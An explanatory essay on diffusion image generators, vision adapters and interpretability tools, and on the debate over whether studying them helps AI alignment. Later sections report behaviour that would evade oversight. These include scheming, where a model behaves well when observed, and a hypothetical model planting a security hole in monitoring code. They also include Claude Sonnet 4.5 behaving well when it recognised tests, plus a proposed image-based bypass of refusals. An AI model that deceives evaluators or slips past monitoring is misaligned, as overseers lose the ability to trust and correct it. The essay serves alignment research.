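# Whether interpreting image generators and vision adapters matters for AI alignment

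## How image generators and vision adapters work, and how researchers look inside them

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A network computes its output with millions or billions of numerical weights, which training sets automatically, without anyone specifying what each is for. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour through its internal representations and computations, whereas older approaches mostly compared inputs with outputs. Most of this work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) judged networks that combine images and text to be comparatively underexplored.

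An image generator produces a picture, usually from a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image are well-known examples. All three are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. A vision adapter feeds the output of an image-processing network into a language model, so that a chatbot can answer questions about a photograph. A language model that takes images as well as text is called a vision-language model.

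People who work on AI alignment disagree about whether interpreting image generators and vision adapters is worth their time. The disagreement depends on how these networks are built, what researchers can learn about them with the available tools, and what each side means by alignment.

### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged images. Training takes a picture x₀, which is just a long list of pixel values, and mixes it with random noise ε:

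xₜ = aₜx₀ + sₜε

The index t sets the noise level. As t rises, aₜ shrinks and sₜ grows, until almost nothing of the picture remains. The network f receives the noisy picture xₜ and the number t, and has to predict the noise. Its training loss is the squared error of that prediction,

L = average of ‖ε − f(xₜ, t)‖²

over many pictures, noise levels and draws of noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, trained their generator with this loss.

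This is ordinary regression. The network cannot recover the exact noise because many combinations of picture and noise would give the same xₜ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the noise patterns that could have produced xₜ.

Predicting the noise also amounts to predicting the clean picture, and *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimising one error minimises the other. Rearranging the mixing formula gives the estimate:

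estimated x₀ = (xₜ − sₜ · predicted noise) / aₜ

Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.5, with aₜ = 0.6, sₜ = 0.8 and ε = 1. Its noisy value is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate for the clean pixel is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.9) / 0.6, or about 0.63. Researchers can run this calculation after any step to see the network's current estimate of the clean image. Early estimates are blurry because they average over all the images still compatible with the heavy noise.

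To generate an image, the sampler (the program that runs the network repeatedly) starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again. Each pass is a denoising step. In the classic version, which *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (2024) writes out, one step takes the noisy picture, subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and rescales:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (βₜ/sₜ) · predicted noise) / √(1 − βₜ) + a little fresh noise

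Here βₜ is the small amount of noise that level t adds during training. The last step adds no fresh noise. Rombach and colleagues say the process usually takes between 25 and 1,000 steps. Every step uses the same weights, and only the picture and t change.

According to *RefDiT* (2026), newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 mix the picture x₀ and noise ε along a simpler, straight path, zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where t runs from 0 to 1. Straight paths need fewer steps, but these generators still use one network to remove noise repeatedly.

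Few image generators now run diffusion directly on pixels. Most of the information in a digital photograph is fine detail that people barely perceive, and Rombach and colleagues observed that earlier diffusion models spent a lot of computing power on it. Training often took hundreds of GPU days, and producing 50,000 samples took about five days on one A100 chip. They therefore trained a separate compression network first. Its encoder shrinks the image by a fixed factor on each side. With a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid of short vectors, which has 64 times fewer positions. Diffusion runs entirely on this grid, and a decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels in one pass. The diffusion network that researchers study therefore works on compressed blocks of the image rather than on pixels.

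### How the prompt enters

The prompt guides what the generator draws. A network called a text encoder first turns each word or word fragment (a token) in the prompt into a vector. A common choice is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The generator then uses attention, a mechanism that language models also rely on, to connect these vectors to positions in the image.

Attention is a weighted lookup. In Rombach and colleagues' design, every image position yields a query vector, and every text token yields a key vector and a value vector. The network compares each query with all the keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

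output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query vector, and softmax turns scores into weights. This is called cross-attention because the queries come from the image while the keys and values come from the text. For the prompt "a red cube beside a blue ball", positions where the cube is forming can put most of their weight on "red" and "cube", and researchers can plot those weights as a heat map over the image.

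The denoising network in that design is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid to a coarse summary and then expands it again, mostly using convolutions (operations that combine neighbouring positions). Current generators have largely replaced the U-Net. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3, introduced a transformer that handles text and image together, and its largest version has 8 billion parameters (weights). *TIDE* (2026) reports that most state-of-the-art generators now use this architecture, which places text tokens and image tokens in one sequence. In each block, according to *Generative Models* (2026), the two kinds of token have separate weights, but one attention operation runs over the joined sequence, so all text and image tokens can draw on each other. The block then splits the sequence and passes both parts on.

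In a U-Net with cross-attention, every layer receives the same text vectors, and only the image representation changes from layer to layer. In the joint design, the text vectors also change from layer to layer and pick up information from the half-finished image. A researcher tracing where the generator represents the cube as red therefore has to search both the text and image representations.

Some of these systems also contain language models. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX encode the prompt with CLIP and Google's language model T5, while Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a full vision-language model, as *DiTailed* (2026) notes. Unified multimodal models use one model to generate both text and images.

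### Two designs for a vision adapter

A vision-language model needs a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, one for each patch. A language model trained only on text can't use these vectors directly, so an adapter has to make them usable. Researchers have mostly used two adapter designs.

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, describes the more elaborate adapter. It connects a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model, meaning that training doesn't change the weights of either. Two new parts between them are trained. The first, the resampler, reduces however many vectors the encoder produces to 64. It has 64 learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from the whole image through attention. The second is a set of cross-attention layers placed between the language model's own layers, with queries from the text and keys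 and values from the 64 visual vectors.

Inserting untrained layers into a working language model would normally wreck it. Alayrac and colleagues avoided this with a gate. If x is the vector the language model holds for a word at some point, the new layer outputs

x + tanh(a) · attention(x, image)

where a is a single learned number for that layer and tanh squeezes it to a value between −1 and 1. Training starts with a = 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the layer then returns x unchanged, and the whole system behaves exactly like the original language model. Training moves a away from zero as far as visual information helps to predict the text. At a = 0.5, for instance, the layer adds the attention output at 46% of its full strength. In the smallest Flamingo model the gates opened quickly at every depth. The design also gives researchers a clean comparison: if they set every gate back to zero, the text-only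 model returns.

The other design is simpler and does not change the language model's internal structure. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA model, multiplied each patch vector by a single matrix W to produce a vector of the same length as the language model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at its input. The model receives these vectors alongside those of the user's question, as if the image were extra words. Each patch becomes a pseudo-word, though nothing in the procedure forces it to resemble a real word in the vocabulary. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, which became a common form of the projector. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) studies a version of LLaVA that turns each image into 576 pseudo-words.

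In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision of its own. They trained only the projector, which has 49.5 million parameters. They scaled each image so that its longer side measured at most 448 pixels. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and merges them in groups of four, so each cell covers 28 × 28 pixels. One of their example photographs becomes a grid of 14 × 16 cells. The projector converts each cell separately into a vector that serves as a pseudo-word, and the language model reads all 224 vectors together with the question.

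| | Flamingo (largest version) | GLM-5.2 with projector |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, frozen | 70 billion parameters | 743 billion |
| Vision encoder, frozen | 435 million | 417 million |
| Trained part | about 10.2 billion | 49.5 million |
| Trained share of the whole | about 13% | about 0.007% |
| Visual vectors per image | 64 | 224 in the example |

Vector widths also differ within a system. In the largest Flamingo model, the resampler uses vectors of 1,536 numbers and the language model uses vectors of 8,192, so the 12 inserted layers have to convert between the two.

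In both systems the language model stayed frozen, so it processes images using mechanisms it learned from text. That makes frozen systems convenient to study, but Lee and colleagues point out that developers build most current vision-language models by training the encoder and the language model together on images and text. Findings about a frozen model may not apply to one whose weights were also trained on images.

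### Tools for looking inside

At each layer, all these networks represent each token or patch as a vector called the hidden state, written h below. Interpretability methods mostly read or alter these vectors. Researchers can read a hidden state to learn what information it contains, but they have to change it and watch the output to learn whether the network uses that information.

A **probe** is a small classifier that someone trains on hidden states. A linear probe computes

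p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To test whether a vision-language model represents where objects stand, a researcher collects hidden states from many pictures, labels each one "cat on the mat" or "cat beside the mat", and trains the probe to tell them apart. High accuracy on new pictures means that the information is there. It does not mean that the model relies on it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* warns. The **logit lens** needs no training at all. It multiplies a hidden state from the middle of a language model by the matrix that normally produces the final word scores, and so shows which word that state already favours. Its weak point is the assumption that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one.

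Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. **Sparse autoencoders** search without labels. They respond to a problem known as superposition: a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

g = S(W₁h + b₁), then h ≈ W₂g + b₂

S sets all but the largest values to zero, and training minimises ‖h − (W₂g + b₂)‖², the squared reconstruction error. Each column of W₂ is a feature, a direction in hidden-state space that ideally represents one recognisable property. The vector for a patch of a tiger's flank might be 3.1 × "stripes" plus 1.4 × "orange fur" plus a small remainder. Researchers guess these labels, usually by looking at the images on which each feature is strongest.

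Diffusion models complicate this method because the same layer runs at every denoising step and its hidden states change as the picture forms, whereas a language model computes each token's hidden states once. Other groups had trained a separate dictionary for each moment in the run, or one dictionary for all of them. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) wanted each feature to cover the whole run and still show when it acts. They generated 50,000 training images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recorded one layer at six moments in each 50-step run. Neighbouring moments are so similar that an ordinary dictionary would use most of its entries on content that persists from one to the next. They therefore predicted each hidden state from the one before it and trained the dictionary on the first state plus whatever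 the predictions missed. Their dictionaries had 3,840 features, of which about 50 were active for any one position.

**Activation patching** tests causes. Suppose a model correctly names the cat in a photograph and fails when noise covers the cat. A researcher saves the hidden states from the clean run, copies those of one layer into the noisy run, and lets the model finish. If its score for "cat" was 9 on the clean picture and 3 on the noisy one, and rises to 7.5 after the copy, then that layer restored three quarters of the difference:

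(7.5 − 3) / (9 − 3) = 75%

Copying hidden states from the clean run into the noisy one shows which states are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from the noisy run into the clean one shows which states are necessary for it. The two methods can give different results, for instance when a network stores the same information in two places.

A **steering vector** pushes the output towards a concept. The standard recipe takes the average hidden state over pictures of cats, subtracts the average over pictures of dogs, and adds the difference while the model processes a new image. Lee and colleagues write the edit as

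h ← h + α · m · v

where v is the steering direction scaled to length one, m is the average length of the hidden states under edit, and α is the dose. A dose of 0.2 therefore moves each hidden state by a fifth of its typical length, whatever the layer. Any sufficiently hard push will change what a model outputs, so a serious experiment also tries random directions at the same dose. If these work equally well, the vector has no particular connection with cats. In image generators, steering of this kind is also one route to concept erasure, the removal of a chosen kind of content from what a model can produce.

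The methods above examine one place in a network at a time. A **transcoder** helps to connect places. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but where the autoencoder reproduces its own input, the transcoder learns to produce the output that a layer computes from that input:

W₂ · S(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ ≈ layer(h)

It can then stand in for the layer, with a short list of active features in place of thousands of entangled neurons. If an earlier feature writes along direction u and a later one reads along direction r, the product u · r gives roughly the strength of the link between them. A chain of such links is a **circuit**, a set of connected features or components that together carry out a task. For example, a circuit might run from "whiskers" and "fur" features on certain image patches to a "cat" feature, and from there to the word in the answer. To test the circuit, researchers switch off a link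 and check that the answer changes as predicted. Automatic methods for extracting circuits appeared first for language models, and in 2025 Lin and colleagues still listed extending them to models that combine images and text as an open problem. They left unified multimodal models out of their survey because of a lack of mechanistic studies to review.

### Two meanings of alignment

Whether this research matters for alignment depends on what "alignment" means. In the stricter sense, it is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, especially when those systems are capable and act on their own. People fear that such a system will pursue a wrong goal, perhaps while hiding it. Others use the word for preventing harm from products already on the market, such as sexual deepfakes, biased pictures, propaganda and instructions for violence. In these cases,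 the problem may be a harmful request that the model follows exactly as the user intended.

In November 2022 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI, jokingly labelled the two sides of the split "Orthodox" and "Reform" in *Reform AI Alignment*. He wrote that Orthodox researchers worry almost entirely about an agentic AI that deceives people to pursue its own ends, and see little value in safety research on existing systems such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Reform researchers, among whom he counted himself, worry at least as much about people using powerful AI as a weapon, and regard work on existing systems as one of the few ways to learn which safety ideas work. His division does not quite match the two meanings of "alignment", since he also expected misuse to become a threat to civilisation. The labels annoyed some readers. *scott aaronson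 on reform ai alignment*, a reply on a rationalist forum, complained that they would sort a research field into tribes.

In the comments on Aaronson's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that feedback from real systems is scarce, but asked for a concrete explanation of how studying DALL-E's failures would reveal which methods can align an agent that may be deceiving its makers. In another comment, Aaronson noted that DALL-E 2 had already needed a safety team before release to keep it from producing violent images and deepfakes. That work is useful, though it may teach researchers nothing about deceptive agents.

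The same ambiguity arose in 2023, when someone asked on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, why its users rarely discussed alignment for image models such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion compared with language models. One person replied, using Aaronson's terms, that racial bias and pictures designed to fool a classifier are real concerns in the Reform sense, but that vision is much less frightening than language in the Orthodox sense, because many animals see better than humans and none has threatened human dominance. Another suggested that image models were weaker because they relied heavily on convolutions, an explanation now outdated by the move to transformers. A third saw value in interpretability methods that work on both images and language, since these are more likely to work on whatever architecture comes next. The respondents hardly engaged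 with one another, partly because they were answering different questions.

Does explaining how image generators and vision adapters work internally help keep capable AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals? Where it doesn't, does it prevent enough harm from products people already use to be worth the effort?

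## The case that they are a low priority

One answer is that it helps so little that alignment researchers should spend their time elsewhere. The argument has four premises:

1. The gravest risk from AI comes from systems that plan and pursue goals.
2. An image generator turns a prompt and some noise into a picture, and has nothing to plan for.
3. In a vision-language model, the language model does the reasoning and the adapter only translates.
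4. Interpretability has few researchers and has yet to prove itself even on language, so breadth can wait.

If all four claims hold, an alignment researcher choosing a next project should choose one on language models. The argument is only about what to work on next, so it doesn't imply that work on image models is worthless or that the people already doing it should stop.

### Nanda's guess

Neel Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave a version of this view around the start of 2023. It appears in the instalment on image models of *200 COP in MI*, his list of "concrete open problems" for people entering the field. Nanda wanted to understand a human-level AI system well enough to help align it. He thought language models were "far more likely to be a core part" of how transformative AI arrives, and guessed that, other things being equal, "marginal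 effort should go towards language models".

He attached many reservations. His expertise was in language models, and he warned that he might have made mistakes about images. He expected transformative AI to have significant multimodal components, and thought that at least some insights carry over from one kind of network to another. He called speculation about which architectures or modalities will matter most "hard and very suspect". He wanted the field to pursue a diverse range of research, and told readers drawn to image models to follow their curiosity.

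Work on image models had also helped convince him that reverse-engineering a network was possible. Researchers at OpenAI had studied a curve-detecting circuit of roughly 50,000 parameters in an image classifier. They understood it well enough to write replacement weights by hand and recover most of the original performance.

Only three of the 18 problems in the instalment concern diffusion models. Nanda asked whether their neurons respond to anything recognisable, whether some neurons handle artistic style, and whether different circuits become active at different noise levels. The guess is almost four years old and predates most of the systems researchers now study. His example of a modern generator was DALL-E 2.

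### Goals and planning

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has described the kind of system that the first premise is about. In forum comments from before mid-2024, he imagined developers using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it achieves. They would train a powerful model this way for a very long time, until it became "generically agentic" and pursued specific outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. He didn't think it was obvious that companies would build powerful AI this way, but said that many people who worry about deceptive AI expect them to. Such a model might scheme, which means behaving well when observed so that it can pursue a goal its developers never intended. He had similar concerns in 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about recent incidents of AIs deceiving people and about how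 cheating for reward could lead to an AI takeover.

In an article from 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team imagined a model that puts a security hole into critical monitoring code. Its developers would urgently need to know whether it was scheming or just confused, and interpretability is clearly useful for finding out. Developers don't face that question when an image generator draws a hand with six fingers, because its training loss doesn't depend on what anyone does with the finished picture.

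A diffusion model moves from coarse estimates to detailed ones, which one could call planning a composition, but each step only changes a grid of numbers. The outside world doesn't respond between steps, so the generator can't try something and then change tactics based on how people react.

Greenblatt's comments on language models suggest a stricter standard, which is that a model can neither reason about consequences within a single forward pass nor hide such reasoning in the text it writes. Most misalignment scenarios, including scheming, would not apply to a model that meets this standard. He thought a language model capable of automating research would probably not meet it. An ordinary image generator should meet it easily, since nothing in its training rewards reasoning about consequences.

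The first premise is compatible with taking misuse seriously. Greenblatt took bioterrorism seriously, and noted that biosecurity experts describe worst cases with billions of deaths, though he wasn't sure he believed them. But that danger comes from a model's knowledge of biology, which is mostly textual. If fabricated pictures began to cause harm on anything like that scale, for instance by helping to start a war, it would be much harder to argue that the gravest risks all come from systems with goals.

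The claim that generators have nothing to plan for could also fail if a company trained one for an outcome such as clicks on advertisements. If researchers then found it adding content that influenced viewers and that neither the prompt nor the developers asked for, the comparison with a passive tool would no longer hold. The claim applies poorly to unified multimodal models, where the same network may both draw and plan, and to agents that use image models as components.

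### The adapter as translator

The case for ignoring adapters rests mainly on their design. The small projector that Lee and colleagues trained for GLM-5.2 handles each cell of the image separately, so it can't relate a warning sign in one cell to an open door in another, let alone work out a response. The vision encoder does combine information from across the image, but it too is tiny compared with the language model, which processes the question and produces the answer. The language model stayed frozen, so all its reasoning was learned from text. This suggests that researchers checking whether such a system is scheming should study the language model using text, where the tools are most mature.

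This premise has the least support in what its holders have said. Nanda's list doesn't discuss adapters, but it treats translation as something to investigate. The fundamental questions that excited him include how multimodal models map images and language into a shared space and what new difficulties this creates.

The premise also fits some designs better than others. Flamingo's inserted layers can alter the language model's computation at many depths. Most developers now train the encoder and the language model together, and in those models there may be no clear boundary between processing images and reasoning.

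To test this premise directly, researchers could train a probe to detect deception from a model's hidden states on written conversations, then show the model the same conversations as screenshots. If the probe works equally well, the adapter has translated the images into a form the model handles like text, and research on text applies to images without extra work. If the probe's accuracy falls sharply while the model still answers questions about the screenshots correctly, the information has reached the language model in a form that the probe misses. Anyone monitoring an agent that takes images as input would then need methods developed for images. A cruder test would compare the model's behaviour on the two kinds of input. If it refuses a written request but complies when the same words appear in an image, that difference matters for safety.

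### Few researchers and unproven methods

Mechanistic interpretability has hundreds of researchers, and they may not have much time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that he hopes they succeed "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". A researcher who spends that time on image generators can't spend it on the systems he had in mind.

Greenblatt doubted that mechanistic interpretability was on track to be useful even for language models. He used the term narrowly, for work that starts from small components such as neurons and circuits and builds up to an overall understanding. He wrote that it "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful" and that it was very far from doing so. He thought methods that start from a model's high-level behaviour had a clearer route to being useful.

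Greenblatt set a high standard for explanations of language models. Suppose researchers replace part of a model with an explanation that people can understand, and the model performs worse. If training an ordinary model to that lower level would take 30% of the computing power the original needed, the explanation has recovered 30% of the training compute. Greenblatt offered to bet against minor improvements to sparse autoencoders ever producing short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75%. The opening statement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a forum debate, took much the same position. It said current work was not yet useful, but that it is hard to be confident a new field won't succeed.

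The best-known expression of this premise compares interpretability to nuclear fusion. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (March 2024), Sonia Joseph, working with Nanda, introduced a software library for studying vision models. Joseph argued that future AI will be multimodal, and called it "crucial for safety and alignment" to build a research field for modalities other than language. One commenter found the word "crucial" odd, given that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful "in any domain or for any task". The commenter likened the argument to saying that researchers can't only study how to build fusion plants in the United States because the world will eventually need them in many countries, when the main obstacle is getting fusion to work at all.

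This is a persuasive argument for working on language models first. If no method can reliably find a hidden goal in a language model, extending an unreliable method to pictures doesn't help much. The commenter also saw no reason why a method that solved the problem for language would fail on vision.

But the comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, because fusion physics is the same in every country, while images and text might differ inside a network in ways that affect the methods. It also treats other modalities only as places to apply a finished technique, but another participant replied that image models might be a better place to develop one.

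Joseph "mostly" agreed with the criticism and said it might change how the project was presented. Someone else objected that interpretability exists to explain models rather than to achieve results. The commenter answered that if the eventual aim is to detect or remove misalignment in very powerful AI, researchers should also try to solve roughly similar problems today. The commenter added that most useful techniques can be shown to beat existing ones at something specific, and thought that interpretability in the broad sense often met this standard but mechanistic interpretability basically never did.

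Three developments would weaken the premise. A method developed on image models might beat simpler methods at a safety task on language models, which would show that studying a broader range of models was worthwhile. Labour might also stop being scarce. Google DeepMind's team wants AI agents to take over much of interpretability research, and reports that agents already carry out some investigations. If that continues, a project on image generators may need only some computing power and a few hours of supervision, which would make the case for delaying it much weaker. Finally, interpretability might prove useful on language models, which would remove the stated reason for waiting.

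### The pragmatic turn

That last development had partly happened by the end of 2025. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Nanda's team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It would instead work on problems on the "critical path" to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Since it doesn't exist yet, the team would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress on the eventual problem. The team would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering vectors, and develop new ones only when these failed.

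The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. In pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted the vector from the model's hidden states, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team acknowledged that such a vector might contain something related to misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour itself, but didn't think this had happened here. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put far more effort into, did no better than the simple vector.

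The team's own work supported this view. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. The prediction was mostly wrong, although the autoencoders were good at revealing things that nobody had thought to look for. In 2025 Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as really boring and effective. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) now lists the team's approach, pragmatic interpretability, as a research agenda.

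These rules make it harder to justify a project on image generators. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda described how his team chooses what to work on. The team starts with everything that might help AGI go well, then narrows it first to what lies on the critical path, then to what interpretability researchers are especially good at, and finally to what they can test on today's models. Nanda's old suggestion of looking for style neurons in Stable Diffusion does well on the last two criteria, but it fails the first unless someone can explain how finding those neurons would help with an AI that may be deceiving its makers. Kokotajlo had asked Aaronson for a similar explanation in 2022.

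Image generators' distance from frontier models also counts against them. The team doesn't recommend toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small for open-ended exploration, because researchers may end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Stable Diffusion, though a real product, is arguably no closer to a frontier agent than GPT-2 is. The team allows projects on distant models only with an especially convincing goal and proxy task. It says insights into such models are rarely useful in themselves and are valuable mostly for showing which methods work. An image project would therefore have to produce a method and show that it outperforms the simple alternatives.

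The Sonnet result, however, undercuts the fusion comparison. Researchers used a model's internal representations to repair a safety test that had stopped working, on one of the most capable models of its day. The commenter could reply that subtracting a vector isn't mechanistic interpretability, and the DeepMind team would agree, since it classes the work as using a model's internals without explaining them. Even so, using a model's internals has now had a small practical success. People who favour language models can strengthen their fourth premise by arguing that simple methods produce results on frontier language models, where behaviour such as recognising tests occurs, so an extra researcher will probably achieve most there. But they can no longer say that nothing is worth trying on images.

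### Where the view leaves room

Several of the Google DeepMind team's positions leave room for image work. The team calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want all of it to stop. It also values work in neglected settings, where discoveries come more easily, and image generators are more neglected than language models.

The team is also interested in applied work that makes current products safer, even without a clear link to AGI. It calls this a diversifying bet, reasoning that a group that kept making real models safer would probably have done something valuable by the time AGI arrived. Such work counts as a success if people outside interpretability actually use the result. A method that stops an image generator from producing sexual deepfakes could qualify if the company running the generator chose it over filtering prompts and finished pictures.

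A less obvious reason to study image generators is that it might help researchers understand how future models reason. Today's language models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people monitor it. The team thinks the field will probably shift to models that reason in vectors, and names diffusion models among the early examples. Nobody knows which current system resembles the eventual ones, so the team expects that studying any of the early examples will be instructive. An image generator doesn't reason in this sense, but it does refine a set of vectors over many steps without producing any words. Methods for following that process might also work on those future models, though the team doesn't make this argument for image generators.

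The fusion commenter also conceded that studying a variety of modalities is "a reasonable research diversification bet", and that researchers should probably run a sanity check to make sure other modalities don't present additional obstacles. Such a check is far smaller than the research field Joseph wanted to build. Researchers might take a method that already works on text, such as the vector that stopped Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, and see whether it still works when the clue that reveals the test appears in a screenshot. A few people could do this in weeks. If the method failed, even people who hold the low-priority view would have reason to support more work on how models process images.

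## The case that image models are good subjects for developing methods

Even if image generators are harmless, they could be worth studying because what researchers learn from them might apply to neural networks in general. The fullest statement of this view is a comment under Joseph and Nanda's 2024 post, replying to the comparison with nuclear fusion. The commenter thought that some insights apply to many kinds of network but are easier to find in some than in others. On this view, someone who came close to fully understanding a convenient image model would learn a lot about interpretation and could return to language models with better methods. The commenter was thinking more of generators and autoencoders (networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it) than of classifiers.

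### Size

The commenter argued that an image generator will be far smaller than a language model that does comparably impressive things, so there is less to explain. It will also be closer in size to the toy models on which researchers try out ideas, so a method that works on a toy model has to scale up less to work on the generator. The commenter called Stable Diffusion "definitely not a toy model", yet it was tiny next to language models, and its autoencoder was smaller still.

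Generators have grown since then. SDXL-Turbo, which Goodfire's *painting with concepts* uses for its drawing tool, has 3.5 billion parameters. The largest version of Stable Diffusion 3 has 8 billion, FLUX.1 has 12 billion and Qwen-Image has 20 billion. But the language model GLM-5.2 is about 37 times the size of Qwen-Image.

Parameter counts make image generators look simpler than they are, though. Explaining how Qwen-Image follows a prompt requires explaining the vision-language model that encodes the prompt. Generators also denoise repeatedly, so making one picture takes a much longer computation than the number of weights suggests. "Comparably impressive" is hard to define, since nobody knows how to compare a convincing portrait with a working computer program. And researchers who want a small model can choose a language model with a few billion parameters.

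Even the small generators are far larger than what people have managed to reverse-engineer. SDXL-Turbo has about 70,000 times as many parameters as the curve-detecting circuit that OpenAI's researchers rebuilt by hand. Experiments on small generators take less compute, which matters to a university group with a few chips, but a complete explanation of one is still out of reach.

### When researchers know the right answer

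Given the text "The cat sat on the", a language model might give "mat" a probability of 30%. Nobody knows whether the best possible model would give it 25% or 40%. If a researcher finds a component that raises the probability by five points, she can say that "mat" makes sense there, but not whether the component made the prediction better or worse. The commenter thought this forced people into coarse judgments and led them to ignore most of the fine numerical detail in what a model does.

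Some image models don't have this problem. An autoencoder should return the picture it received. A coordinate network, which stores one picture or scene in its weights, takes a position as input and returns the colour there. Researchers can build a scene in 3D modelling software, train a network on pictures of it, and look up the true answer at any point. People can build autoencoders for text too, as the commenter acknowledged. But useful products already contain image networks of this kind, so researchers don't need an artificial model to get a known answer.

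The advantage is a little smaller than it sounds for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses the picture so heavily that it can't return an exact copy. The researcher knows the target, but not the best output any network could achieve with so little information.

Diffusion models, which the commenter didn't include among the examples, also have a known ideal of a kind. The best possible denoiser averages over the pictures compatible with a noisy one, and for a finite training set that average has an exact formula, as *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) notes. If training simply adds noise of strength σ, then for training pictures x₁ to x_N and a noisy picture x the average is

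m(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

where each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) and the weights sum to one. Training pictures close to x count for more, and the preference for close ones sharpens as the noise falls.

Suppose there are two one-pixel training pictures, with values 0 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.8. At σ = 0.5 the pictures' weights are about 0.23 and 0.77, so the ideal denoiser outputs 0.77. At σ = 0.1 the second picture gets practically all the weight, and the output is 1. By the end of a run, the ideal denoiser has therefore reproduced a training picture. Real generators usually produce new ones. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) shows samples from the ideal denoiser next to samples from two trained networks of different design. The two networks produce pictures that closely resemble each other but don't match the ideal denoiser's.

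The denoising formula gives the right answer for the training set, not for pictures in general. But it gives an answer for every noisy picture, so researchers can measure exactly how a trained network departs from that ideal and ask why. A similar method for language would count which words followed each passage in the training text, but it would give no answer for most of what users type, because those passages never occurred there.

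Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, proposed an answer for networks built from convolutions. These networks compute each part of an image mainly from the surrounding patch, and apply the same rule everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli added these two restrictions to the formula. The restricted denoiser compares small patches instead of whole pictures, so it can produce a new image by combining patches from different training pictures. After they fitted one quantity, the patch size at each noise level, their formula predicted the outputs of trained networks with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 on four standard datasets, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. For networks that also use attention, as most current generators do, the median r² fell to about 0.77 on the one dataset they reported.

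This result strongly supports the commenter's argument, since nobody can predict a language model's outputs from a short formula. It also made rival explanations easy to compare. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes work by Lukoianov and colleagues, who traced the reliance on nearby pixels to the training pictures. They used the best denoiser that only takes weighted sums of pixels, with weights that depend on how pixel values vary together across the training set. Nearby pixels are the informative ones in ordinary photographs, but in a collection of faces that all sit in the same position, distant pixels are informative too, and trained networks use them. When the researchers altered the training set's pixel statistics too slightly for anyone to see, the networks learned to rely on different pixels. Their simple denoiser predicted trained networks'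 outputs better than several recent formulas, and the most accurate formula so far combines their account of locality with Kamb and Ganguli's.

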